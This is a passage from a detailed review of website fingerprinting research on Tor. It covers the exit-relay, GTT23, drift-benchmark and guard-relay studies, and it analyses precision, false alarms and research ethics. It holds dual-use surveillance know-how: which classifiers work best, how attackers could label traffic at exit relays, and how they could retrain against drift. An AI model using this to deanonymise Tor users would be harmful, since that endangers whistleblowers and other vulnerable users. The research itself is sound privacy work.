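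An alarm with low precision can still lead to an arrest. Panchenko and colleagues concluded that authorities could not reliably use the attack to convict people but might use it to narrow down a list of suspects. In the example with *r* = 1,000, the alarm reduces 1,001,000 visits to 5,940 and keeps 94% of the visits the authority wants. Low precision protects people only where someone requires better evidence before police act. Without that requirement, police willing to search homes or seize phones could find the rest of their evidence that way, even though most of the visits that led them there would have been innocent.

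A wrongly flagged person may also find the accusation hard to answer. Tor Browser keeps no history between sessions, so there may be no record of the page that was open. If the person reads that page every day, the false alarms will look like regular visits to the monitored page. Wang compares the problem to forensic analysis, where he says similar failures have led to wrongful convictions.

Website fingerprinting can do harm even when it raises no alarm. Wang points out that a whistleblower who faces even a 10% chance of exposure on each visit may decide to stay silent.

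## The exit-relay study, 2022: the first test on genuine Tor traffic

Earlier experiments relied almost entirely on automated browsers, because the operator of a guard relay cannot see which sites users visit and so cannot train a classifier on those visits or check its guesses. In 2022 Cherubin and colleagues published the first evaluation to use genuine Tor traffic with known destinations. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at USENIX Security, one of the main conferences in the field.

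### Labels from the other end of the circuit

A Tor exit relay must look up a site's domain name before connecting to it, so the relay's operator can pair the traffic pattern on a circuit with the domain. Because Tor Browser gives each site its own circuit, the first domain on a circuit normally identifies the site.

Cherubin and colleagues described how an attacker could also train a classifier on traffic at an exit relay, then use it on the user's side of the network, at a guard relay or an internet provider. Anyone may run an exit relay, and others cannot detect that its operator is recording traffic patterns.

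Tor software picks a new exit for every circuit, so a single exit eventually handles some of almost every user's browsing. Its traffic includes inner pages, pages loading at the same time, pages loaded in old browser versions, and sites on no popularity list. The labels are coarser than in a laboratory, however, because a news site's front page, articles and videos all get the same label even though their traffic may look quite different.

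### Protecting the people in the data

The team ran a guard and an exit on the live network in 2020 and a new pair in 2021, and had to avoid deanonymising the people who used them. The exits replaced each domain with a keyed hash, a code that is the same every time a domain appears but can't be traced back to the domain without the key. The team destroyed the key afterwards. The guards passed on data only for circuits that the team's own automated browsers had marked with a signal, so the team never classified a real user's traffic at a guard.

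They chose a classifier, Triplet Fingerprinting (2019), that let them avoid keeping traces on disk. It uses a neural network to turn each trace into a short list of numbers, and is trained to make these lists similar for visits to the same site. The classifier stores one average list per site. It labels a new trace with the site whose average is closest, or as unmonitored if none is close enough. To add a trace to an average, the program needs only the old average and the number of visits behind it, so it could discard each trace within seconds. It always guessed a trace's label before learning from it, so it was never tested on a trace it had already learned from.

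The Tor Research Safety Board, which advises on studies of the live network, reviewed the plan beforehand. Its reviewers called the risk "small" but worried that the team might learn which sensitive sites people visit. The hashing was meant to prevent this. The reviewers also suggested using volunteers, but the team decided against it because volunteers would not represent the full variety of Tor users.

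These precautions had scientific drawbacks. The team deleted the classifiers at the end, so nobody can rerun the tests. It also cannot say which sites were easy to recognise, because it never knew the sites' names.

### Four phases

Cherubin and colleagues divided the work into four phases:

1. They trained the neural network on a day of exit traffic to the 100 sites that people visited most through their relay.
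2. They compared classifiers trained on synthetic and genuine visits, and tested both on genuine traffic at the exit.
3. They trained and tested on genuine traffic at the exit, with monitored lists of different lengths and popularity.
4. They measured how much accuracy fell when a classifier trained at the exit had to label traffic at the guard. All the visits in this phase were their own.

The team tested at the exit because it was the only place they could safely check guesses about real users. A real attacker would have no use for fingerprinting there, since the domain is already visible. An attacker would face genuine traffic at a guard, and no phase tested a classifier on that.

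In the first phase, limited hardware kept the team from using more than 100 example traces per site, and training the network on that many took two days. The attack was 30.0% accurate on the popular list with 25 traces per site and 58.5% accurate with 100. Deep Fingerprinting had 1,000 traces per site in 2018. The later results might have been better with more computing power.

### Synthetic and genuine training data

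For the second phase, the team loaded 1,000 web pages ten times each with an automated browser. They then recorded nearly 1.2 million traces at the exit over a week in April 2021. Only 183 of the 1,074 domains from their crawl appeared in the genuine traffic. From these they drew ten random lists of five sites, each site with at least 100 visits, and tested only whether the classifiers could tell if a visit went to any site on the list.

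They report average precision, which is roughly the mean of the classifier's precision as the threshold loosens and recall rises from 0 to 1. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the base rate.

A classifier trained only on synthetic visits scored 0.03, while one trained on genuine visits scored 0.52. A third, trained first on synthetic visits and then on genuine ones, also scored 0.52, so the synthetic data did not improve the score.

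Only the best of the ten lists scored 0.52. The next two scored 0.42 and 0.41, and six of the ten scored 0.05 or less, even with genuine training data. An attacker who picked five sites at random would more likely have failed than come close to 0.52.

The two sets of training data also differed in amount, freshness and range, which probably explains some of the gap between 0.03 and 0.52. The classifier trained on synthetic visits had ten visits to each page, all from before the test. The other continued training throughout the week on new visits to whichever pages people opened on a site. The gap is still strong evidence that a small laboratory collection does not prepare a classifier for real Tor traffic.

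### How many sites an observer can monitor

The third phase produced the study's best-known results. During one week in July 2020, the exit handled 3.9 million traces of visits to 671,149 sites. When the team monitored 5 popular sites, accuracy was above 95%. It fell below 80% with 25 sites and to about 60% with the full list of 100.

Accuracy here includes correctly rejected visits, so with five monitored sites a classifier can score well by rejecting nearly everything. The paper's appendix describes this problem and gives two more informative figures for the full popular list. The classifier identified the right site for over 70% of monitored visits, and when it reported a monitored site, it was right about half the time. Both figures use the real mix of traffic at that exit, so they are more useful than precision measured on an artificial mix.

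The average precision for popular sites is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of values. The text reports 0.83 for one monitored site and 0.82 for five, with a rapid drop for longer lists. The legend of the accompanying chart gives 0.571 and 0.669 for the same two cases, and between 0.627 and 0.683 for lists of 25 to 95 sites. If the text is right, an observer does much better with a few sites than with many. The legend's values instead show that the length of the list made little difference to average precision, and that 75 sites gave a better score than one.

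The legend's pattern is plausible. A longer list of popular sites covers a larger share of all visits, which raises the base rate and with it the precision. The team also points out that adding one very recognisable site can improve the score for the whole list. But the team deleted the models and distances, so outsiders cannot recalculate the values.

The attack failed on this measure for less popular sites. The team ranked about 100,000 sites by one day's visits and chose one at random from each successive group of 100. Only 307 of the 1,000 chosen sites appeared during the test week. The best average precision on any list drawn from them was 0.103, for a list of 50 sites. It was 0.007 for a single site and 0.000, to three decimal places, for five. The classifier had few training examples for most of these sites, and their low base rate would have reduced precision even with better training.

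### An average inflated by one site

The classifier missed most visits to most sites on the less popular list, yet its accuracy there was about 60%, the same as on the popular list. Cherubin and colleagues attribute this accuracy to a few sites that were easy to recognise and very frequently visited. One had more than 15,000 traces, and the classifier recognised almost all of them. The team suspects that these traces came from Tor Browser's regular checks for updates rather than from people's visits, but could not confirm this because the labels were hashed.

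As a simplified example of this effect, suppose a classifier recognises all 15,000 visits to one site and misses all 10 visits to each of 300 others. Averaged over visits, its accuracy is 83%, because it recognised 15,000 of 18,000. Averaged over sites, its accuracy is only 0.3%, because it recognised one of 301.

The explanation probably accounts for only part of the 60%. The paper defines accuracy over all traces, and 15,000 is about 0.4% of the week's 3.9 million. If the team applied that definition, most of the score must come from correctly rejecting unmonitored visits. Either way, the accuracy figure gives almost no indication of how well an observer could detect visits to a little-known site.

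### Some sites are much easier to recognise than others

The team therefore also counted how many visits the classifier missed for each site:

| Share of a site's visits missed | Popular sites | Less popular sites |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 25% | 45 | 12 |
| 25% to 50% | 29 | 18 |
| 50% to 75% | 10 | 15 |
| Over 75% | 11 | 262 |
| Total observed | 95 | 307 |

The classifier identified more than three-quarters of the visits to 45 of the popular sites, but fewer than a quarter of the visits to 11 others. It missed over 90% of the visits to six of those 11. Two people who use Tor in the same way could therefore face very different risks if they read different sites.

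More training examples generally helped, but the classifier recognised some sites well after only a few. *How Unique is Your .onion?* had already found large differences in how easily sites hosted inside Tor could be recognised. Cherubin and colleagues suspect that the choice of sites decides whether an attack works. The second-phase results are consistent with this, as scores for the ten random lists of five sites ranged from 0.02 to 0.52.

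Because of these differences, padding all traffic heavily enough to protect the most recognisable site would waste bandwidth on sites that are already hard to identify. The team suggests that defences should vary by site, for example in how much padding they add. They also think defences simpler than researchers had assumed might be enough against real attackers.

The table covers only missed visits. Even if the classifier rarely misses visits to a site, it may still produce many false alarms for that site if others resemble it, so an observer would need to know both error rates for each site.

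### From the exit back to the guard

A guard and an exit can record the cells of the same page load in different orders, because requests reach the guard first, replies reach the exit first, and cells take time to travel between the two. If a reply leaves the exit just before the next request arrives there, the exit records the reply before the request. The guard records them in the opposite order, because the request passed through it on the way to the exit and the reply has yet to arrive.

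To measure the effect, the team loaded pages through their own guard and exit and recorded each visit at both ends. They had enough data for 922 sites. They trained classifiers on half of the traces and tested them on the other half, in a closed world. In the slides for their conference talk, Cherubin and colleagues give these results:

| Monitored sites | Trained and tested at the exit | Trained at the exit, tested at the guard | Loss in percentage points |
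|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 91.2% | 86.4% | 4.8 |
| 50 | 76.2% | 65.1% | 11.1 |
| 750 | 52.2% | 34.1% | 18.1 |

The loss is small with five sites, but with 750 the classifier loses more than a third of its correct answers. The slides therefore call the exit results an upper bound on the attack's accuracy. That bound holds only for this classifier and training method. A different classifier could do better, and so could an attacker who corrected for the change of position.

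An attacker could also train at the guard, using synthetic visits. In the fourth phase this worked better than training at the exit, but the test visits were also synthetic, which favoured guard training. The team preferred exit training because synthetic data had done poorly in the second phase, but Shadbeh and colleagues call exit training "an unnecessary handicap".

### The authors' conclusion and its limits

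Cherubin and colleagues conclude that an attacker who wants to monitor more than about 5 to 25 sites is unlikely to succeed, but that one who targets a particular site and browser set-up might. They provide good evidence that broad monitoring is unlikely to work with methods like theirs, but weaker evidence that this holds for all attackers.

One reason is that the study labelled traffic by domain. Somebody looking for readers of a single article needs to recognise that page, and a classifier trained on pages from across the site may do this badly. A classifier trained on the page itself might do better, though it would also have to distinguish it from other pages on the site. The study didn't test how well either kind of classifier recognises a single page.

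The team also had few examples of most sites. On the day they sampled, people visited 114,112 sites through the exit, 80% of them only once. An attacker with several exits could collect more examples, or could add visits of their own. The team acknowledges that a real attacker could also store traces for longer and try other kinds of classifier, both of which the study's safety rules prevented.

The team used only one classifier, designed to work with little data rather than to maximise accuracy. The main test lasted a week, and accuracy stayed stable because the classifier kept learning from new visits. The study did not cover sites hosted inside Tor or attacks by internet providers. The team expects attacks by providers to be less accurate because a provider must first separate the traffic of several circuits.

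### GTT23: genuine traces that other researchers can use

Jansen, one of the three authors, later worked with Wails and Johnson to build GTT23, a dataset that others could test. They recorded it at eight exit relays over 13 weeks in 2023. *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) reports that it contains 13.9 million circuits to 1.14 million domains.

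This time the researchers kept the traces, so they needed different safeguards. They recorded one circuit in five during three of the weeks and one in fifty during the other ten, so any particular visit is probably missing. They hashed the domains, destroyed the secret value used in the hashing, and left out the exact times. The Tor Research Safety Board raised no objections and preferred that they share the data only with verified researchers who ask for it. Someone who recorded users' traffic during the same weeks could still try to match it with the dataset, but they would have to work out which site a hashed label stands for.

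Half of the circuits in the study carried 25 cells or fewer, enough for about 10 kilobytes, while more than 90% of web pages need over 450. Most circuits therefore did not carry a complete page, and many may have failed. About 4% did not use the usual web ports, and most of those connected to services that look up who has registered an internet address. An observer could ignore very short traces, so they do not necessarily make complete page loads harder to recognise.

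Jansen and colleagues also compared genuine traces of at least 1,000 cells with two recent synthetic datasets that include several pages per site. The length of genuine visits to the same domain varied more at nearly every point in the distribution. The typical domain was also much rarer, accounting for 0.05% of the genuine traces compared with 0.4% and 1% in the synthetic sets. Both differences would make fingerprinting harder, because greater variation makes each site's pattern less distinct and rarer domains lower the base rate.

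As in the 2022 sample, 80% of the domains in GTT23 appeared only once, so a classifier can't be trained on one visit and tested on another for most sites in the dataset. Those domains may have had other visitors, because the relays handled a small part of Tor's traffic and the researchers kept only a fraction of that.

### The repositioning study and a later correction

GTT23 contains only exit traces, so it cannot directly show how traffic looks at a guard. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024), in *Repositioning Real-World Website Fingerprinting on Tor*, addressed this by replaying exit traces through large simulations of the Tor network and recording them at the simulated guards. The team trained and tested more than 3,500 classifiers, according to the University of Edinburgh's notice for a talk by Jansen, *10 March 2025* (2025). They concluded that fingerprinting real users is harder than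 researchers had thought, and that studies using only synthetic data may greatly overestimate its success.

Training at the exit also reduced accuracy more in the repositioning study than in the 2022 study. *CELLSHIFT* (Jansen, 2026) gives the repositioning study's estimate of the reduction as 17% in the median case and 93% in the worst.

The same paper reports that the simulated guard traces were too short because the replay had left out many of Tor's control messages. Jansen found this flaw while investigating two surprising results. In the first test, he recorded 31,680 page loads at a real guard and a real exit at once, to compare ways of estimating guard traces from exit traces. The simulated guard traces were less like the real guard traces than the unaltered exit traces were. In a separate test, Deep Fingerprinting, trained on guard traces, labelled 88% of exit traces correctly but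 only 81% of the simulated ones.

This weakens the repositioning study's exact figures more than its general conclusion. Jansen notes that the same flaw affected both the training and the test traces in the work on GTT23, which may have reduced its effect. He also got low results on genuine traffic with a different method, which uses each exit trace to estimate what the guard would have recorded.

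For that test, Jansen used 1,000 traces of at least 1,000 cells for each of the 100 most popular sites in GTT23. The dataset was almost the same size as the one in the 2018 Deep Fingerprinting experiment, where the classifier scored 98.3% on 95 sites. On the genuine traces, the classifier scored 46% when he trained it on unaltered exit traces and 70% when he corrected the training traces for the change of position and added variation in network delay.

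The two experiments differ in their labels as well as their traffic. In 2018 each label stood for one homepage, while in GTT23 it stands for everything people did on a domain, so the drop from 98.3% to 70% doesn't measure how much harder it is to recognise a genuine visit to a known page. Still, a classifier with near-perfect laboratory results can misclassify three in ten real visits, even in a closed world where every visit goes to one of 100 popular sites.

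The 2022 study relied on one classifier, Triplet Fingerprinting, which Jansen's comparison also tested. On the same genuine traces, it scored 41% without the correction and 60% with it. Deep Fingerprinting, the best classifier in the test, scored 5 points higher without the correction and 10 points higher with it. Robust Fingerprinting, a method from 2023, reached only 16% even with the correction. Changing the training data improved Triplet Fingerprinting by 19 points, about twice as much as switching to Deep Fingerprinting would have. The 2022 results therefore probably underestimate what a better-prepared attacker could achieve at a guard.

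## The 2025 multi-condition benchmark: drift and other departures from the laboratory

The classifier in the 2022 exit-relay study stayed accurate all week because it kept learning from newly labelled visits. Most fingerprinting classifiers are trained only once, but the traffic they have to recognise keeps changing. Researchers call this traffic drift. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven published attacks under drift and five other conditions that laboratory studies usually leave out.

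### How a classifier goes stale

In February 2014, Juarez and colleagues recorded 40 visits to Google's German homepage over three days. The traces fell clearly into two groups by size, because some visits loaded the usual logo and others a larger Valentine's Day drawing.

A classifier trained on the plain page learns the length and order of its bursts. When the drawing appears, one burst grows and everything after it shifts later in the trace. The classifier still labels the trace with the best-matching site, which may now be the wrong one. The observer won't notice the mistake without checking the classifier against fresh labelled visits.

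A page can also vary within a single day. Some sites set their language by the exit relay's location, and the English version of ask.com produced about five times as much traffic as the German one.

In 2014, Juarez and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 popular pages and retested it on the same pages over the next 90 days. Its accuracy fell below 50% in less than ten days. Rimmer and colleagues later found a slower decline when they retested their networks on 200 sites 3, 10, 28, 42 and 56 days after training. The networks lost little accuracy in the first ten days, and after 56 days they still labelled at least 66% of visits correctly. Rimmer and colleagues had trained them on 2,000 traces per site, compared with the 36 per page that Juarez and colleagues used. They had also recorded the traces over two weeks, so the training data probably included some of each site's ordinary variation.

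The convolutional network began with the highest accuracy of the three networks and lost the most. The recurrent network, which reads a trace in sequence and used only the first 150 cells, began with the lowest accuracy and lost the least.

### Changes in the sites, the network and the pages visited

Xinhao Deng, who led the 2025 benchmark, also led a study that separates the causes of drift. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Website Fingerprinting Attacks against Traffic Drift*, changed one condition at a time for 102 sites. They report F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high. These are their closed-world results for two attacks:

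| What changed after training | Deep Fingerprinting | Robust Fingerprinting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 76.2% | 88.9% |
| The sites: 270 days passed | 44.5% | 59.6% |
| The network: the user was in the UK instead of Singapore | 50.1% | 17.4% |
| The pages visited: inner pages instead of homepages | 31.4% | 44.8% |

The team attributes the loss of accuracy over 270 days to changes in the sites, although the Tor network also changed during that time. Traffic shifted much more for some sites than for others, so an average is a poor estimate for any one site.

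Moving the user to another country altered the traffic less than the other changes the team measured, yet it nearly disabled Robust Fingerprinting, an attack that counts packets in fixed-length time slots. The team blames the failure on settings that suit only certain network conditions. Juarez and colleagues had seen a similar failure in 2014. A classifier trained in Leuven was 67% accurate there but 9% accurate on traffic from New York, while one trained in Singapore fell only from 76% to 69%. They suspected that Singapore and New York were more alike because both machines sat in data centres run by the same company. *Mitigating Proxy-Induced Traffic Drift in Website Fingerprinting via Model-Agnostic Traffic Tailoring* (2026) reports that commercial proxy services can also cause drift.

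Accuracy also depends on which version of Tor Browser the user runs. In 2014 a classifier trained on version 3.5 scored 76% on the same version, 72% on a minor update and 16% on an older release.

A classifier trained on homepages on the morning of the test would have had the same difficulty with the 17,739 inner pages the team tested, so the age of the training data did not cause the losses on those pages.

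### Eleven attacks under six conditions

The benchmark covers attacks published between 2018 and 2024. Deng and colleagues built a separate test for each condition:

- **Defences:** They took about 1,000 traces from each of 95 sites and disguised each trace with WTF-PAD, Walkie-Talkie or Front, chosen at random. Front adds dummy packets near the start of a page load.
- **Drift:** They trained on traffic to 102 sites from 13 March 2024 and tested on traffic from 14, 30, 90, 150, 270 and 480 days later.
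- **Several tabs:** They simulated two to five pages loading together, using 100 sites and 58,000 traces.
- **Partial loads:** They cut traces from 95 sites after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the loading time.
- **Open world:** They used genuine visits from GTT23, with 100 monitored sites. The test had about 10,000 monitored visits and 20,000 unmonitored ones.
- **Few training examples:** They returned to the 102 sites from the drift test and updated each classifier with only ten new traces per site, from day 270 or day 480.

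The table gives accuracy, except for several tabs, where the measure is average precision on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Attack | Defences | Drift | Several tabs | 40% of loading time | Ten new traces, day 480 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Robust Fingerprinting | 95.8% | 69.1% | 0.03 | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| ARES | 95.3% | 66.0% | 0.78 | 8.1% | 61.3% |
| Holmes | 94.6% | 64.6% | 0.26 | 90.5% | 44.7% |
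| Var-CNN | 90.1% | 61.9% | 0.57 | 43.2% | 54.1% |
| Tik-Tok | 89.1% | 58.5% | 0.47 | 37.2% | 51.8% |
| NetCLR | 64.9% | 54.7% | 0.19 | 40.9% | 23.2% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 70.4% | 52.5% | 0.46 | 40.7% | 43.2% |
| TMWF | 65.5% | 46.8% | 0.52 | 28.2% | 44.2% |
| BAPM | 57.5% | 45.2% | 0.39 | 20.9% | 39.1% |
| Triplet Fingerprinting | 57.7% | 41.0% | 0.08 | 32.9% | 42.9% |
| Rimmer and colleagues' network | 32.0% | 37.1% | 0.11 | 32.0% | 29.4% |

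Robust Fingerprinting performs best against defences, under drift and with few training examples, but it ranks last when several tabs are open, where it does no better than chance. ARES, which predicts separately for each site whether it is present, performs best with several tabs open but ranks last on partial page loads. An observer would therefore need to know the user's conditions in advance to choose the best attack.

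**Defences.** The scores above 94% are suspiciously high, because Walkie-Talkie should hold an attack that uses only packet direction to about 50%. If that limit applied to a third of the traces, overall accuracy could not much exceed 83%. The simulated version probably left differences in timing, since attacks that used only packet direction scored between 32% and 70%. These results are weak evidence that attacks can defeat Walkie-Talkie as designed.

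**Drift.** Each drift score pools tests made between two weeks and sixteen months after training, and the benchmark gives no score for the first day, so Robust Fingerprinting's 69.1% does not show how quickly it declined. In the 2026 study, which reports results by age, the same attack had an F1 of 87.6% after 14 days, 72.0% after 90 and 59.6% after 270. An accuracy figure needs both the date of the test and the age of the training data, because the same attack can produce any of these numbers. Drift can also affect recall and precision differently. At a real guard relay, Shadbeh and colleagues saw Deep Fingerprinting's recall fall from 0.95 to 0.58 in six months, while its precision at *r* = 10 fell from 0.985 to 0.836.

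**Several tabs.** When two pages load at once, their packets interleave, and a single burst may contain packets from both. In 2014 Juarez and colleagues opened a second page in the background between half a second and five seconds after the first. Accuracy fell from 77% to between 8% and 10%, even though they accepted either page as a correct answer. Later methods such as ARES can recover much of this loss, at least on simulated mixtures of 100 known sites.

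An attack may have to identify a page from a partial load, either because the user leaves early or because a censor wants to block the page before it finishes loading. Holmes, which was designed for this case, had an F1 of 52.9% after a fifth of the loading time and 90.2% after two-fifths. Deep Fingerprinting had 14.8% and 42.9% at the same points. By four-fifths, most attacks had recovered, with Deep Fingerprinting at 92.8%, but ARES had reached only 45.5%.

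**Open world.** Var-CNN did best, with an *r*-precision of 50.3% at *r* = 1 and 36.3% at *r* = 5. About half of its alarms were wrong even when monitored and unmonitored visits were equally common. If both figures come from the same threshold, the *r*-precision formula implies that for every 100 correct alarms at *r* = 1, about 80 others named the wrong monitored site and 19 came from unmonitored visits. At *r* = 100, the same error rates would give a precision of about 5%.

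Most errors at *r* = 1 were thus confusions between monitored sites. The traffic was genuine, each label covered a whole domain, and the classifiers had only about 100 training traces per site. Any of these could have lowered the scores, so the test does not isolate the effect of an open world.

**Few training examples.** Ten new traces per site brought Robust Fingerprinting to 81.3% on day 270 and 70.0% on day 480. Triplet Fingerprinting, designed to learn from few examples, reached only 49.1% and 42.9%. NetCLR scored 22.1% and 23.2%, which is hard to interpret because it averaged 54.7% in the drift test without any new traces. In the 2026 study, labelled updates raised the model's F1 on day 270 from 43.9% to 56.8%, so the benchmark's update method probably did not suit NetCLR.

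### Why the losses cannot be multiplied

Real users may meet several of these conditions at once, for example by opening three tabs on a site that has changed since training, over a connection unlike the observer's. Multiplying the shares of accuracy that survive each condition assumes that their effects are independent. Under that assumption, an attack that kept 80% of its accuracy under drift and 70% with several tabs would keep 56% under both.

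That calculation assumes that the two losses are independent. If they mostly affect the same visits, the combined loss is smaller, because a visit the classifier already gets wrong can't be counted as a second error. The combined loss can also be larger, because one condition can worsen the effect of the other. A redesigned page may still match its old pattern better than those of the other 101 sites, which is enough for a closed-world classifier to identify it, but an open-world classifier can also reject it as unmonitored.

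In the 2026 study, for example, Robust Fingerprinting had an F1 of 87.6% in the closed world and 86.0% in the open world after 14 days, so the open world seemed to make almost no difference. Multiplying that small loss by the closed-world loss from drift predicts an open-world F1 of about 58% after 270 days, but Deng and colleagues measured 36.8%.

Multiplying figures from separate tests can also be too pessimistic. With 270 days of drift and overlapping page loads, Robust Fingerprinting had an F1 between 48.5% and 51.3%, depending on how much the loads overlapped. Judging by its near-chance result with several tabs in the benchmark, it should have failed almost completely. The two papers mixed the traffic differently and used different measures, which is another reason not to multiply such figures.

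*Beyond a Single Perspective* concludes that current attacks are hard to use directly in practice because real environments often combine several difficulties. The inference is reasonable, but the benchmark covered only a few combinations, such as drift with few new examples. Juarez and colleagues likewise acknowledged in 2014 that they had not studied combinations in depth.

### The cost of keeping up

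An observer can respond to drift by collecting new data. *Realistic Website Fingerprinting By Augmenting Network Trace* (2023) reports that Wang and Goldberg proposed maintaining a fresh training set. The attack therefore remains possible despite drift, but the observer has to keep collecting data and retraining instead of training once.

Juarez and colleagues calculate the amount of data as *D* = *n* × *m* × *i*, where *n* is the number of pages, *m* the number of noticeably different versions of each page, and *i* the number of visits to each version. If pages change every *d* days, the observer has to update the data every *d* days. With 100 pages, three versions of each and 40 visits to each version, one round takes 12,000 page loads. Repeating it every ten days averages 1,200 page loads a day for as long as the surveillance lasts.

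Collecting the data takes much longer than training on it. Rimmer and colleagues needed about two weeks to record each group of 300 sites with 240 browsers running in parallel, but training and testing a network on 200 sites took between 8 and 91 minutes. At that pace, the oldest traces are about two weeks old when training begins.

Updates can be much smaller than the original collection. In the benchmark, Robust Fingerprinting scored 81.3% on day 270 after an update with ten new traces per site, about 1,000 visits in all. Without an update, the same attack recognised about 63% of visits after the same interval in the 2026 study. Short lists of sites may need even less updating. *Seamless Website Fingerprinting in Multiple Environments* (2024) reports that nine-month-old training data reduced performance by 10 to 15 percentage points on lists of 10 to 20 sites, and by 5 to 8 points after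 the classifier had adapted. For longer lists, *Adaptive Webpage Fingerprinting from TLS Traces* (2020) considers retraining practical for a fixed set of fewer than 500 pages, but says the work required grows quickly with hundreds or thousands of changing pages.

The 2026 study also tested an attack that adapts using unlabelled traffic. This raised Robust Fingerprinting's F1 after 270 days from 59.6% to 82.3%, so an observer may not need to collect labelled data for every update. But the benefit was small when the unlabelled traffic covered only 40 of the sites, and on unfamiliar inner pages F1 rose only from 44.8% to 55.2%. All the traffic came from the researchers' own browsing.

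Even with recent data, the observer has to match the user's circumstances. Juarez and colleagues asked whether an observer who already knew that much about the user would still need the attack.

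## The guard-relay study, 2026: strong results against a real Tor background

Cherubin and colleagues tested on genuine visits at an exit relay, but Shadbeh and colleagues worked at a guard relay, where a real attack could take place. They could not see which sites real users were visiting, so they used real traffic only as background and made the monitored visits themselves. In March 2026 they reported that Deep Fingerprinting, by then eight years old, detected more than nine in ten of those visits with few false alarms.

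### Automated visits in a genuine background

The team ran its guard in Canada and placed automated Tor Browsers in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. For the main experiments, the browsers repeatedly loaded 103 web pages from sites ranked just below 10,000th place on a public popularity list. Traffic from other people's Tor clients served as the unmonitored background. The team chose obscure pages so that real users would rarely open them, because correctly detecting such a visit would count as a false alarm.

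In the main test, the classifiers were trained on visits from Australia and tested on visits from Canada. A round trip to the guard took about 223 milliseconds from Australia and 68 from Canada. The background traces used for testing were also a month newer than those used for training.

Only about 112,000 of the study's more than 800,000 traces came from real users. The team generated the rest with its own browsers and recorded over 330,000 of those on its own machines instead of at the guard. The main test used about 80,000 background traces and about 21,000 automated visits from each of the two countries.

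A guard must process users' addresses to forward their traffic, but the team never stored those addresses or the traffic's contents or destinations. It kept the direction and timing of cells and temporary numbers that showed which cells belonged together, then deleted those numbers before releasing the data. It also shuffled the genuine traces and reset their timestamps to start at zero. For the first year, only researchers who sign an agreement can obtain the traces. Someone who had recorded the same traffic elsewhere might match it to a released trace, but would learn nothing about the destination.

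Shadbeh and colleagues write that they did not try to classify real users' traffic. But to measure false alarms, they had to run classifiers on real traces and count how many were labelled as monitored pages. They had no stored addresses, so they could not connect any label with a person. Cherubin and colleagues were stricter and ran no classifier on real users' traffic at a guard. They consulted the Tor Research Safety Board, as did the GTT23 team. The ethics appendix of the 2026 paper names no review board.

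### The main result

Deep Fingerprinting reached a recall of 0.922 and a precision of 0.956 at *r* = 10, where one visit in eleven goes to a monitored page. A detection counted as correct only if it named the right page. This is harder than the 2018 open-world test, which accepted any monitored label.

The real background seems to have made almost no difference. The F1 score, which here combines recall with precision at *r* = 10, was 0.939, compared with 0.945 for the same classifier on the 2018 laboratory data. Critics of laboratory studies had expected the variety of real Tor traffic to cause many more false alarms.

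Perhaps they overestimated that problem. But all the monitored visits in this study were automated and the background traffic was not, so a classifier could have rejected some background traces because they looked like human browsing, rather than because of the page visited. The team trimmed the traces to remove the most obvious signs of automation but did not report a direct test for this effect. One such test would give the classifier automated visits to unmonitored pages. If it raised more false alarms on those than on real users' traffic, the published false-positive rate would be too low.

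The average was high because the classifier did well on almost every page. With the false-positive rate set at 0.5%, it missed or mislabelled less than a quarter of visits for 97% of the pages. The exit-relay study's classifier did that well on fewer than half of the popular sites.

Six pages never reached a recall of 0.75, even with 200 training examples each. They included a regional gaming platform, a non-governmental organisation and a technical reference page. The team suggests that real users may have visited these pages, which would have trained the classifier to treat them as background. That is unlikely to be the main cause, because a page at this rank should receive at most one visit in 10,000, or about eight in the whole background collection, and eight examples would hardly outweigh 200 labelled ones. Unless the pages are much more popular on Tor than elsewhere, a resemblance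 to other pages is a better explanation.

At a recall of 0.90, increasing the background training traces from 2,000 to 20,000 cut the false-positive rate from about 0.8% to 0.2% and raised precision at *r* = 100 from 0.530 to 0.802. Adding more examples of the monitored pages helped less. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, increasing the examples per page from 70 to 200 raised recall from 0.90 to 0.94.

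The team also repeated the test without circuit numbers, to imitate an internet provider, and Deep Fingerprinting's F1 fell only from 0.939 to 0.920. The test was easier than a provider's real task, because the team took the start and end of each monitored visit from its own browsers' logs and used circuit lifetimes to divide up the background. A provider would have neither, so the small drop is little evidence of how well it could separate several open tabs.

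### What *r* = 10 assumes

Shadbeh and colleagues chose *r* = 10 as a benchmark. At *r* = 1 the best classifiers all score close to 1, and at *r* = 1,000 false alarms overwhelm them. A value of 10 would be fairly realistic for a list of very popular pages. Wang, who also worked on the guard study, had found values between 14 and 33 for four volunteers and the 100 most popular pages. For pages ranked below 10,000th place, 10 is far too low.

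The site in 10,000th place can receive at most one visit in 10,000, because 9,999 other sites receive at least as many. Shadbeh and colleagues give this as the limit for a list of 100 such pages, but the ranking alone guarantees it only for each page. The limit for 100 pages together is one visit in 100, so *r* is at least about 100. Under a common rule of thumb, a site's visits are proportional to one divided by its rank. With a million sites, the 103 pages would then receive about one visit in 1,400.

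The precision figures published for *r* = 1 and *r* = 10 imply a false-positive rate of about 0.34%, with about 0.9% of monitored visits assigned to the wrong monitored page. At the same threshold, precision would be roughly as follows:

| *r* | Where the value comes from | Precision |
|---:|---|---:|
| 10 | The benchmark | 0.96 |
| 100 | The largest share of visits the ranking allows | 0.73 |
| 1,400 | The rule of thumb | 0.16 |
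| 10,000 | The paper's own limit for the whole list | 0.03 |

When *r* is high, an observer would use a stricter threshold. At a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, Deep Fingerprinting still classified at least three-quarters of visits correctly for 71% of the pages. If overall recall at that threshold were 0.75, precision would be about 0.5 at *r* = 1,400 and 0.13 at *r* = 10,000. So despite the paper's strong result, most alarms could still be false if someone used the attack to screen all of a guard's users for rarely visited pages.

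After cleaning, the team kept only about 1% of the circuits at the guard, and 0.1% in a later collection. Most of the discarded circuits carried too little data to be any of the monitored pages. An observer could reject them on the same grounds, so they would cause no false alarms. Discarding them therefore doesn't mean that the true *r* is 100 or 1,000 times higher, because both *r* and the false-positive rate apply only to the traces that remain.

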